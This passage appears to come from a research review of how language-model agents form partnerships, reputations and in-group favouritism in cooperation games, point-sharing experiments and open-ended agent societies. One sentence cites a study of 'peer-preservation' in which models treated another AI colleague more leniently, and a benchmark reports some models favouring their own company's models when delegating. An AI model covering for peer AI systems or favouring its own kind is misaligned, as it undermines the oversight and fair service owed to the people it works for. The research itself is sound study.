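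Replacing the messages with a 1 or a 0 made cooperation fall sharply unless the agents knew in advance which number was good. Even when they knew, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. Unlike a single digit, a written judgement can record what a donor did and whether the witness thought it was justified.

Every agent in this game reads the same gossip about a defector, so they all avoid that agent. The gossip doesn't create favourites, because no partnership can last.

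### A steady partner or strangers with records

If a good public record were as useful as shared experience, agents would have little reason to stay with one partner. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Six models played four games in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. In one condition, agents kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds of their play together. In another, they met random new partners every round and saw each partner's last three rounds with others.

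Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The average score was 0.07 when agents had no history and no further rounds to play. It rose to 0.59 when they kept the same partners, but only to 0.32 when they met new partners whose records they could see. These averages cover all four games and are imprecise, with margins of about 0.14.

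The average fell to 0.23 with a longer record that also showed how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, even though this information should help an agent recognise justified punishment. Reputation also tended to be more effective in the Prisoner's Dilemma when agents saw fewer past rounds, which is similar to Liu and colleagues' finding that long histories can reduce cooperation. Letting a third party make players' decisions (0.70) and letting players sign contracts with payments attached (0.80) both worked better than steady partners.

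The models also gave little credit for good conduct, cooperating less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no history. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against agents that had just defected, so a bad record clearly hurt an agent.

The models may have become more cautious with everyone after being cheated, rather than distrusting cooperators in particular. All agents started together, so partners without a history appeared only in the first round. By the time an agent met someone who had just cooperated, another partner might already have cheated it. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could introduce a newcomer in round 8 and compare how agents treat it with how they treat an established cooperator in the same round.

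The models' written reasoning suggests that they distinguished new partners from steady ones. With new partners, they cited uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of decisions. They occasionally cited reciprocity with steady partners, but not with new ones.

CoopEval found much weaker results for reputation than Ren and colleagues or Zhu and colleagues did, for several possible reasons. CoopEval's agents met partners running on different models, some of which often defected. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few such agents may be enough to spoil everyone's interactions. The records also listed actions under neutral labels, without anyone's opinion of them, whereas gossip included a judgement. And CoopEval's agents had to play with whomever they met, while agents in RepuNet could cut ties. CoopEval's agents could punish a defector only by defecting themselves,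 which damaged their own records.

The gap between 0.59 and 0.32 gives an agent a practical reason to keep a partner that cooperates. Staying for this reason would be an instrumental preference. The average for steady partners even includes pairs that settled into defection, which an agent free to leave could have abandoned. CoopEval assigned all the partners, so its agents could not choose whether to stay.

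## Favouring a group and favouring an individual

Agents may also favour a partner because of its group, before the partner has a track record. Since the early 1970s, when Henri Tajfel and colleagues developed the minimal-group experiment, psychologists have studied how little it takes to produce such favouritism.

Researchers split people into two groups on a trivial basis, such as which of two painters they prefer. Each participant then divides money or points between two others, knowing only their code numbers and groups, so nobody can favour a friend. Participants never allocate anything to themselves, so they cannot profit from the decision either. People are fairly even-handed but still tend to give more to their own group. They also tend to accept a smaller total for their group if that puts it further ahead of the other one.

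Researchers adapted the experiment to language models by putting the group names in the prompt. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), 64 agents in two groups chose among 13 ways of dividing points between two recipients. The agents picked roughly balanced options when both recipients belonged to the same group, and leaned towards their own group when the recipients belonged to different groups. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) replaces the arbitrary groups with similar and dissimilar personas, so it tests something closer to homophily.

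Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, used six small open models and let twenty agents in two groups interact for 500 turns. The software matched agents at random, and the active agent chose how to treat its partner, for example by complimenting, criticising or cooperating with it. Each action changed trust scores by a fixed amount on a scale from 0 to 1. When the group labels were hidden, agents trusted both groups about equally by the end. When the labels were visible, agents trusted their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100 depending on the model, and the gap was still growing at the end. But agents saw their trust scores before every action, so a small initial bias could reinforce itself. The final gap therefore reflects both the labels and the accumulated history.

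### Separating the label from the history

Chen designed an experiment to measure favouritism towards a group and towards an individual separately. Each society has eight agents, split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. The software keeps a log for each agent of what it gave and received, with names and groups. Each agent then makes a series of single decisions, again dividing ten points between a member of each group. Every decision is a separate call to the model, with no memory of the others. Matched conditions differ in only one respect. Chen ran about 4,400 societies on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

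Favouritism is the number of points the candidate from the agent's own group receives minus the number the other candidate receives. The label effect is favouritism when the agent sees the labels but no history, minus favouritism when it sees neither. The history effect is favouritism when it sees both, minus favouritism when it sees only the labels.

Chen measured both effects in two versions of the task. In the first, as in Tajfel's experiment, the agent has to give away all ten points. In the second, it can keep some.

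| Model | Label effect, free | History effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.86 | 1.22 | 1.55 | 4.76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.72 | −0.24 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
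| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Without labels or history, GPT-4.1 mini can't tell which candidate belongs to its own group, so its favouritism should average about zero. In the free version, the label alone adds 6.23, with the model giving about 8.1 points to its own group and 1.9 to the other. Ten rounds of history add only 0.42, for a total of 6.65. In the costly version, the label adds 1.84 and the history 3.77, for a total of 5.61. The totals are similar, but the label accounts for 94% of the total in the free version and only 33% in the costly one.

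Some of the fall in favouritism occurs because agents that can keep points have fewer to give away. In a separate test of the prompt, such agents kept about four. If GPT-4.1 mini gave away six points and divided them as unevenly as it had divided ten, its favouritism would be 3.7, so keeping points could explain a good part of the fall to 1.84, but not all of it. Keeping points also complicates the history effect. On all but two of the OpenAI models, agents kept at least 3.4 points without a history and at most 2.8 with one, so agents with a history had more points to divide unevenly.

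It is also unclear how much giving up points matters to a model, since the points cannot be exchanged for anything. The free version included a reminder that the agent would receive nothing either way. When Chen deleted this reminder, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half to a quarter, although the agent still received nothing. Chen suggests that a free split encourages the model to act out its group membership, and part of that encouragement evidently came from the wording.

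Still, the label effect fell by about 2 to 7 points on all 12 OpenAI models where it had been above 3 points. In the costly version, the history effect reached about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 models. It also grew with the number of rounds. On GPT-5.6 Terra it was close to its maximum after two rounds, while on GPT-4.1 it was still rising after ten.

### Strangers, aliases and scripted histories

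Chen tested whether the history effect came from agents favouring the particular members who had been good to them by introducing two newcomers, one from each group, who had not dealt with anyone. On GPT-4.1 mini, the history raised favouritism between these newcomers by 3.49 points, compared with 3.77 between familiar agents, so the agents were mostly favouring the group rather than particular members.

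Chen also ran an alias test, giving the familiar candidates new names while the log kept the old ones. With the labels hidden, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, and from 6.58 to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents had been recognising the candidates by name and using what the log contained about them. Favouritism that persists when labels are hidden can therefore come from recognising individual candidates rather than from the lasting group bias that earlier researchers had inferred.

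When group labels were visible, giving candidates new names made almost no difference on 11 models and changed favouritism by at most 1.4 points on the rest. Once agents could see a candidate's group, its individual identity hardly mattered. But in live play, members of a group often behave alike, so a candidate's record and its label lead to the same choice.

Chen therefore replaced the live rounds with scripted histories. In one script each group favours itself, in another everyone splits evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favours the other group. In a fourth, each group favours itself except for the two candidates. The insider, who belongs to the agent's group, always gives the agent 0 to 2 points out of 10, and the outsider always gives it 8 to 10. The table shows favouritism in the costly version with the labels hidden.

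| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
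| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

On every model, agents whose own group had favoured the other group also favoured it. This reversal would not occur if the agents had a fixed loyalty to their own group, or if they were just repeating accounts of minimal-group experiments from their training data. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed in their group, and that the group label leads them to extend this behaviour to strangers.

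### When an individual's record outweighs the group

When the insider was stingy and the outsider generous, the eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider and the four smallest favoured the insider. The first and last columns of the table have the same group norm but differ in how the two candidates treated the agent. Favouritism differs between these columns by 17.8 points out of a possible 20 for GPT-5.6 Terra, but by only 1.7 for GPT-4.1 mini. Some models shifted back towards the group when labels were visible. GPT-4.1, for example, went from favouring the outsider (−1.6) to slightly favouring the insider (+0.5).

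This is the closest the core tests come to a partner preference. The agent favours the outsider despite its group because of how the outsider treated it, and giving the outsider points earns the agent nothing in the test, though it might still expect a return in a later round. But the agent may be rewarding generosity in general, in which case an outsider that had been generous to somebody else would be favoured just as much. To test this, an experimenter could have the agent choose between two members of the same group with equally generous records, only one of which had been generous to the agent.

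Chen also tested whether ties to individuals survive a change of group. These societies had three groups of four, and agents went through scripted futures in which they either stayed in their group or joined another. After moving, agents on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured a stranger from the new group over a stranger from the old one. The models differed in how they treated old group members they knew. GPT-5.6 Terra, o4-mini and the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models switched their favour to the new group entirely. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra and o3 kept giving to old members who had treated them well, even though they now treated strangers from that group as outsiders, so the group label can't explain their continued giving.

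Chen offered agents a free move to another group 2,304 times, and agents on eight models never accepted. But when the richest other group invited agents to join, 93% of GPT-4o agents and all GPT-4o mini agents did, compared with at most 3% on six stronger OpenAI models and 2% on the Claude models.

Grudges against individuals lasted longer than grudges against the group. Chen scripted five rounds in which two named members of an agent's own group targeted it while the others went along. On 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, agents then gave much less even to members who had not taken part, mostly keeping the points for themselves. Fifteen neutral rounds later, favouritism towards the group on GPT-5.6 Terra depended on what had followed the attack:

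| What followed | Favouritism towards own group |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The two culprits apologised | 6.1 |
| They returned the points | 6.9 |
| The rest of the group reprimanded them publicly | 9.3 |

On the stronger models, none of this helped the culprits, who still received about 0 of the 10 points from their victim. The complete record, including the attack, remained in the log throughout, so the result doesn't show whether a grudge would survive a new session in which the agent had to find the incident in its own notes.

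When one member of a group cheated in a tournament, agents on 14 models stopped giving that member points but treated the rest of the group much as before. Sharing a prize didn't lead agents to treat the group better, although Chen had predicted that it would. On GPT-5.6 Terra, however, sharing raised a cheating winner's own allocation from 0 to 5.6 points. Chen's explanation is that one act changes an individual's reputation, while agents infer a group's norm from repeated behaviour.

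### Models that take no side in live play

GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions after live play, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did much the same. An experimenter with only these results would conclude that the models have no group bias.

Astra showed 5.61 points of favouritism when it read a scripted history in which each group had favoured itself. Chen then split that history in two. Astra showed almost no favouritism (0.23) when it saw only its own past allocations, but 4.96 points when it saw only those of others. In live play, every Astra agent starts with an even split, so the others have only even splits to copy. Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. Opus 5.5 copied favouritism towards the other group and repaid a generous outsider, but it hardly copied favouritism towards its own group.

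Whether Astra agents come to favour a group may therefore depend on whom they meet first. Researchers could test this by placing them in a society with a few agents that run on another model and favour their own group from the start. For now, results from the older models in Chen's study are a poor guide to how newer models behave on their own, because some of the newest don't start favouring a group.

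Chen compared four versions of the prompt and found that the wording of the task also matters. Rewriting the costly task in plain prose reduced the history effect from 3.77 points to −0.10 on GPT-4.1 mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 on GPT-4o, so the worked example above depends on one particular prompt. On nine stronger models, the history effect stayed above 2 points in all four versions. The label effect in the free task was sensitive to wording even on strong models. Replacing "group" with "team" raised it to the maximum of 10 on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

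### Do agents favour their own model family?

Outside experiments, the groups agents can see are more likely to be real ones, such as each agent's model family. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five open model families. In one game the agents had to agree on a leader, and in another they voted on whom to remove. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. The researchers counted how often a recipient then adopted the sender's vote, and looked for clusters of agents that followed one another.

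They scored how well the clusters matched the model families, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. Without labels, scores were between 0.02 and 0.08. When agents saw everyone's true family, scores rose to between 0.24 and 0.76. They then shuffled the labels, so that a Qwen model might appear as Gemma to itself and to the others. The clusters mostly followed the false labels, and colour names also worked as labels, so the agents were not recognising relatives by their writing style.

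The labels also made the groups less effective. In the strictly cooperative tasks, labelled groups needed 30% more rounds on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

Agreement within a family does not necessarily reflect any liking for its members. Agents choosing a leader from otherwise indistinguishable candidates may use the label simply because it is the only information they have. The researchers also ran a version in which agents answered difficult science questions and the elected leader's answer counted for the group. Clusters formed along the labels there too, which makes a lack of other information a less complete explanation, although the agents still had to elect someone.

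*DecisionBench* (2026) measured which models agents delegate work to. Agents could choose from ten other models, and the benchmark compared the share of delegations that went to models from the same company with the share expected from random choice. GPT-5.5 chose its own company's models 3.65 times as often as chance, although it made only 52 delegations, and Gemini 3 Flash chose its own company's models 1.48 times as often, over 594 delegations. Anthropic's models were neutral, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models less often than chance (0.70 times).

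Random choice is a weak baseline because the models may differ in ability. Agents from other companies sent a disproportionate share of their work to Anthropic's and Google's models, so some models were popular across companies. As in the earlier example of 100 requests, it would be better to compare how often GPT-5.5 chose OpenAI models with how often other companies' agents chose the same models.

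Models might also favour their relatives without seeing a label, if they like text that resembles their own. In a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues, five models each chose between a person's description of a product, paper or film and one written by a model. The models preferred the model-written text much more than people did. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to see whether each model particularly liked its own writing. The method first adjusts for the fact that some models write more appealing text and some choose model-written text more readily. Any extra preference for a model's own text should remain after this adjustment.

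Żatuchin's study found that models favoured descriptions from their own family by only 1.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that includes zero. The study would very probably have detected an effect of five points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the question bears on that business. Żatuchin notes that other studies, in which models grade one another's answers, have found advantages of about 3 to 12 points for models from the judge's own family.

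### AI agents and humans

If agents do form sides, they might treat all AI systems as one group and people as another. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested this in *LLMs Trust Their Own* by measuring conformity. They showed each of 12 open models a question with the same wrong answer from seven other participants, then recorded how often the model switched from its own answer to the wrong one. Without group labels, the models switched 13.3% of the time.

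| Division into groups | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from other group |
|---|---|---|
| Two colours | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Own model family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI systems and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |

Models followed participants labelled as AI systems slightly more than unlabelled ones. They followed those labelled as human slightly less, but this difference was not statistically clear. Arbitrary colour labels had at least as large an effect as model-family labels. Most differences became too small to detect when the models reasoned step by step before answering, so agents that reason by default may show little of this favouritism.

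In Wang and colleagues' point-sharing experiment, agents stopped favouring their own group when the prompt described the other group as entirely human. They suggest that models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which holds back a bias they otherwise have. They found that the bias could return when agents were unsure whether the others were human.

Labels can even make models favour people. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI judges comparing literary texts chose the AI-written one 49.7% of the time when they didn't know who had written it. The figure fell to 39.6% when a label correctly identified the text as AI-written, and rose to 62.7% when the label wrongly credited a human. The models in Laurito and colleagues' study chose between unlabelled texts, so models can prefer AI writing and still be biased towards texts credited to humans.

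The way researchers ask the question can also reverse the answer. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, had eight models rate their trust in human experts and algorithms on various tasks, and every model rated the experts higher on average. In a second test, the models saw ten predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and bet on which would predict better next time. One was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the expert was the better predictor in half of the trials. An unbiased model should have bet on each equally often, but when the task was predicting student performance, for example, the models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time. The study used models available in mid-2024, and a prediction algorithm is not quite the same as another AI agent.

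A particular colleague's past behaviour may matter more than whether it is an AI. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, models treated a colleague more leniently when a record described a history of trust, and a replication found similar leniency toward humans.

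## Pairs that form when agents may talk to anyone

In most of the experiments so far, software paired the agents or gave each one a short list of partners to choose from. In a few simulations, the agents choose whom to contact. Researchers place them on something like a social network and record who keeps talking to whom. They need to run the same simulation repeatedly to tell whether a partnership is predictable or accidental.

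Published simulations often don't make clear whether they were run more than once. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) checked 28 of them for the details needed to rebuild the simulation. They could not determine the number of runs for about 37%, and no paper fully specified its main call to the language model. Such missing details can affect the result. When Downes and colleagues rebuilt a game in which agents must agree on one of two names, one name won 7 of 20 runs. After they reworded the prompt so that the model answered as a player instead of an outside observer, that name won all 20.

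Adding more agents to a run does not replace repeating the run. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, set up groups of eight copies of one model that differed only in a private briefing. After 30 rounds of discussing a budget, the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted about 0.18 rating points per trait more than those of identically briefed copies that had not talked. Copies that wrote alone for just as long also shifted, and the experiment couldn't clearly separate the effect of talking to others from the effect of a long history. Either way, agents in one run influence each other, so Zheng and colleagues count each run as one observation, and by that standard a single run with fifty agents is also one observation.

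### Fifty agents without a task

Alisch and colleagues ran the same world of fifty agents ten times, for about 700 hours in all. Every agent ran on Qwen3.5-122B and had a fixed persona and an initially empty memory that it wrote itself. Agents could use a public feed, private messages and shared group workspaces. An agent woke up when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity. It could then read, reply, post, write in its memory or stop. It had no task, and nobody suggested whom to contact.

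At set times, the researchers copied every agent's complete state and tested the copies outside the running world, so the tests could not influence the agents' relationships. The saved states also let the researchers swap memories between agents later.

Two agents counted as in contact in a given hour if either of them messaged or mentioned the other, or read something the other had written. If A read B's public posts every hour, the two counted as in contact every hour, even if B never responded. Private messaging was usually mutual, with 82% of the links from a sender to a recipient matched by a link back.

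### A pair's progress, hour by hour

Each hour, every pair is in one of four states. The percentages are averages over the ten worlds.

| State | Meaning | What happens in the next hour |
|---|---|---|
| New | Never in contact | The pair leaves this state at first contact |
| Talking | In contact for fewer than seven hours in a row | 56.5% fall silent, 4.2% become sustained, the rest keep talking |
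| Sustained | In contact for seven or more hours in a row | 81.4% stay sustained, the rest fall silent |
| Silent | In contact earlier, but not now | 1.4% start talking again |

Only about 7% of stretches of contact between two agents reach seven hours and become sustained. The rest end sooner, and pairs that fall silent rarely resume. Nearly all agents are in contact with others in the first hours, but after 65 hours only a few pairs still form the core of the network. On average, an agent has 3.2 sustained partners during a run and spends 58% of its sustained contact with one of them.

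These partnerships were shorter than "sustained" suggests. If every pair had the same 81.4% chance of continuing each hour, a pair that had just reached seven hours would last about four more on average, and only one in eight would last another ten.

The chance of continuing rises with each hour of contact and levels off at about seven hours, which is why Alisch and colleagues set their cutoff there. They describe this as reinforcement, meaning that contact makes further contact more likely. But the average would also rise if some pairs were more likely to continue from the start. Suppose half of all pairs have a 40% chance of continuing each hour and the other half have a 90% chance. After the first hour, the average is 65%. By the seventh, almost all the 40% pairs have dropped out and the average is close to 90%, although no pair's chance of continuing has changed.

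### How many of the same pairs came back

Of the 1,225 pairs that fifty agents can form, 23 became sustained in at least four of the ten worlds, many more than luck alone should produce. With 3.2 sustained partners per agent, each world has about 80 sustained pairs (50 × 3.2, divided by 2 because each pair has two members), or 6.5% of the total. If every pair has this 6.5% chance in every world, the probability that a given pair becomes sustained in exactly four worlds is 210 × 0.065⁴ × 0.935⁶, or about 0.25%, where 210 is the number of ways to pick four worlds out of ten. Including five or more worlds raises the probability to 0.27%, which gives about three pairs among the 1,225. The researchers calculated 3.5 using unrounded figures.

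Much of that gap comes from agents that have many partners. The stricter baseline described earlier, which swaps partners at random but keeps the number of partners each agent has, predicts 12.2 pairs.

| Worlds in which the pair became sustained | Pairs observed | Expected with equal chances | Expected given each agent's number of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 544 | 604.8 | 549.1 |
| 2 or more | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
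| 3 or more | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 or more | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 or more | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 6 or more | 2 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Compared with the stricter baseline, 1.9 times as many pairs as expected recurred in four or more worlds, and 2.7 times as many in five or more. None of the 400 reshuffled versions reached 23. Something other than sociability therefore brought certain agents together repeatedly.

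However, it affected few pairs. No more pairs than expected were sustained in two or three worlds, and 370 of the 544 pairs were sustained in only one. The ten worlds produced 806 sustained pairings, counting a pair once for each world in which it was sustained. The 23 most persistent pairs account for 101 of these, about 50 more than expected for pairs that recur so often. That excess is 6% of all sustained pairings. The network's overall shape was much more predictable across worlds. Of 37 measures of structure and behaviour, 32 met the researchers' criterion for stability.

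Every world began with empty memories, so when the same two agents paired up in more than one world, the cause has to be something present from the start, such as well-matched personas, their names or their positions in a list. Recurrence is therefore weak evidence of a partner preference. Some of the 370 pairs that appeared only once may have developed such a preference through early luck, like the buyers in the fish-market model. Others may just have had one long conversation, and we can't distinguish the two cases by counting pairs.

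### What first contact predicted

Alisch and colleagues looked for signs in a pair's first two hours that the pair would become sustained. They scored the agents' messages on 11 emotions and 241 personality traits. To do this, they ran each message through a separate language model and measured how closely the model's internal activity matched a pattern typical of, for example, loving or angry text. The scores describe how a message is worded and don't show whether the agent felt anything.

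The researchers subtracted the average scores of all agents at the time from each agent's scores to isolate what was distinctive about its messages. They then checked whether the two agents in a pair were aligned, meaning they differed from the average in the same direction, and whether both differed strongly. Pairs that met both conditions became sustained at 1.24 times the usual hourly rate when measured by emotions and 1.30 times when measured by traits, an increase from 4.2% to a little over 5% an hour. Strong expression made no clear difference without alignment, nor did alignment without strong expression. Misaligned pairs did worst, at 0.69 times the usual rate for emotions and 0.59 times for traits.

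The similarity of two agents' personality questionnaire results had no detectable relation to whether they became a sustained pair, and agents with similar persona texts paired up only very slightly more often. By contrast, models do tend to choose similar partners when they pick from labelled lists. The first-contact effect barely changed after the researchers controlled for how each agent usually wrote, so it seems to depend on that particular first exchange.

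First-contact expression added little to forecasts once the amount of early conversation was known. The researchers trained a statistical model on nine worlds and used it to rank the pairs in the tenth. Based on first-contact expression, the model ranked a pair that became sustained above one that didn't 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Persona similarity alone gave 55%. The model reached 75% using how much the two agents wrote to each other in the first two hours, how evenly they did so and how active they had been before. Adding expression to the amount and balance of early conversation improved the result by only 0.1 percentage points.

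A matching tone could therefore be a by-product of a lively conversation. Two agents who exchange many messages about a wedding will both sound happy, and they will also have more unanswered messages to come back to. The matching tone could equally have encouraged them to write more. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the tone of the first messages while keeping their number the same.

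### Moving one agent's memory into another

The saved states made it possible to test whether copying one agent's memory to another also copies its ties.

The first transplants tested behaviour in general. The researchers added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to one world and exchanged memories between it and twenty ordinary agents. They then gave copies of the agents 40 test tasks. An agent with another's memory moved about 60% of the way towards the behaviour of the memory's original owner. Exchanging personas instead had nearly as large an effect. All twenty exchanges involved the same authoritarian agent, so the proportions might differ with a less extreme agent.

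The researchers did a second set of transplants in a running world, where the recipients could contact anyone. They chose two active agents, Leonard, whose steady partner was Mary, and Jacquelynn, whose steady partner was Lakesha. They swapped the two agents' memories and conversation histories but left their personas and accounts in place. They then let the world run for 24 hours and compared it with a continuation in which they had changed nothing.

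| | No exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from Jacquelynn's account to particular agents | 53 | 1,148 |
| Share of these to Lakesha | 100% | 10% |
| Share of these to Leonard's former partners | 0% | 37% |
| Messages from Mary to Leonard's account | 574 | 0 |

With Leonard's memory, the agent using Jacquelynn's account kept her persona but mostly stopped messaging Lakesha and began messaging many of Leonard's contacts. This supports the idea that an agent's ties to particular partners can come from its record of past dealings. However, more than half of its messages went to agents who had not been steady partners of either Leonard or Jacquelynn. Leonard had also been far more active than Jacquelynn, and his partners were among the most frequent public posters, so any agent that became as active as he was might have ended up contacting them.

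Leonard's account, by contrast, sent all 272 of its messages to Mary, even though it now held Jacquelynn's memory. It still followed Mary on the public feed, so the agent kept receiving Mary's posts and answering them. This pattern came largely from a platform setting, though it would look like devotion to Mary in a message log.

Mary's memory had not changed, so its behaviour provides an unplanned alias test. Mary sent nothing to Leonard's account, despite the 272 messages from it, but sent 30 messages to Jacquelynn's account, which now posted the way Leonard used to. Mary apparently responded to conduct rather than to the name. However, this is a single case, and 30 messages are few compared with the 574 that Mary would otherwise have sent to Leonard.

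Agents given another agent's memory shifted their choice of contacts about a third of the way (0.32) towards that of the memory's original owner, on average across the agents that could be compared. Their choice between private messages and public posts shifted almost all the way (0.93). Memory thus affected how agents communicated more than whom they contacted. The transplants in the running world involved only two pairs of agents. They also transferred notes and conversation history together, so it is unclear which of the two preserved the ties.

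### The same test with other models and personas

Alisch and colleagues repeated their analysis with two other models run on their own hardware, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and with personas from three other collections. Only the original combination of model and personas produced more recurring pairs than the stricter baseline predicted.

| Model or personas | Worlds | Sustained partners per agent | Share of sustained contact with top partner | Pairs recurring in 3 or more worlds (expected) |
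|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original combination | 10 | 3.2 | 58% | 56 (53.3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 2.6 | 61% | 11 (21.4) |
| PersonaHub personas | 5 | about 5 | 47% | 29 (41.6) |
| Anthology personas | 5 | about 5 | 50% | 19 (24.6) |
| Twin-2K-500 personas | 5 | 13 | 25% | 153 (200) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 | 23 | 13% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 39 | 5% | – |

Llama 4 Scout is the most important comparison because its agents were at least as selective as the original ones. They had favourites within a run, but different ones each time. No pair of Scout agents recurred in four or more worlds, compared with 1.9 pairs expected from the baseline. If the excess over the baseline had been as large as in the original worlds, the expected number would have been about 3.7, and the chance of finding none would have been about 2%.

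Oddly, the Scout worlds fell below the baseline rather than matching it, possibly because random swapping often pairs two very sociable agents. If sociable agents actually have mostly quieter partners, the baseline overestimates how many pairs will recur. It might then also be too strict for the original worlds, which would make their 23 recurring pairs more surprising.

The results for the other personas are less clear because five worlds are too few to reliably detect an excess of recurring pairs. The researchers could not reliably detect it in random sets of five of the original ten worlds either. Those sets still tended to exceed the baseline, with 11.4 pairs recurring in three or more worlds against 7.3 expected, while the other three collections of personas all fell below it.

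Gemini agents stayed in sustained contact with 39 of the 49 other agents and had no favourite. This may partly be due to the definition of contact, since an agent that skims the whole feed every hour counts as being in contact with everyone who posts. When agents keep up with nearly everybody, most pairs will form again in a repeat of the same world whether or not the agents prefer each other, so their recurrence is weak evidence of preference.

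The first-contact effect was only somewhat more general. For emotions, it also appeared with the PersonaHub and Anthology personas (1.20 and 1.18 times the usual rate), but not with the Twin-2K-500 personas or across ten Scout worlds. The first Scout world looked like a successful replication, with 1.39 times the usual rate, higher than in the original worlds, but nine more brought the average down to 1.04.

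Recurrence also depends on how long a pair must stay in contact to count as sustained. The excess over the baseline holds for any threshold from five to ten hours but disappears at four. All five researchers work at Prior Computers, which has not released the software that runs the worlds, so an outside group would have to build its own version to repeat the experiment.

Finally, these agents had no task. Alisch and colleagues expect that agents with a shared task, or with jobs that require many contacts, would keep broader networks. An agent with work to finish might need several of the 46 neighbours (out of 49) that it could ignore without loss if it had no task.

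### Ties that depend on rewards and scoring

Agents can also meet repeatedly without remembering each other. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) describes 30 simulations of a technology forum, each covering 30 days. The agents had no memory and saw only a few earlier messages when they opened a thread. Even so, 5.9% of the links between agents involved repeated exchanges, compared with 8.7% on the real forum that the simulation copied. Tomašević and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the missing memory. Replying to each other within a thread was apparently enough to produce about two-thirds of the human rate.

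In other simulations, the designers reward contact directly. Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (*Learning to Make Friends*, 2025) had 30 agents running on GPT-4o mini discuss climate change for 15 rounds, and each agent could take three actions per round. The agents' instructions described rewards for exchanging messages, finding new topics, attracting likes, receiving mentions and replies, and getting friendly responses. In some runs, a "coach" (another prompt to the language model) also gave each agent a few tips per round, which the agent had to follow where possible.

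The software measured the tie between two agents on a scale from 0 to 1. After an interaction, the tie grew by a fraction of its remaining distance to 1, and the fraction was larger for better interactions. In a round without an interaction, the tie shrank by a fixed percentage. For example, suppose a tie stands at 0.5, an interaction scores 0.8, and only the part of the score above 0.2 counts. If growth isn't capped, the tie grows by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, to 0.8. If the two agents don't interact in the next round and the tie shrinks by 10%, it falls to 0.72.

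Coaching raised the median number of ties per agent but increased reward only modestly. The coach was instructed to encourage "variety in partners and topics", so the extra ties were to be expected. An agent that kept returning to one partner would often have been going against its coach's advice. Agents with a strong reward for social contact were also instructed, when planning, to reply to anyone who had messaged them in the previous round, so some of the reciprocity came from the prompt.

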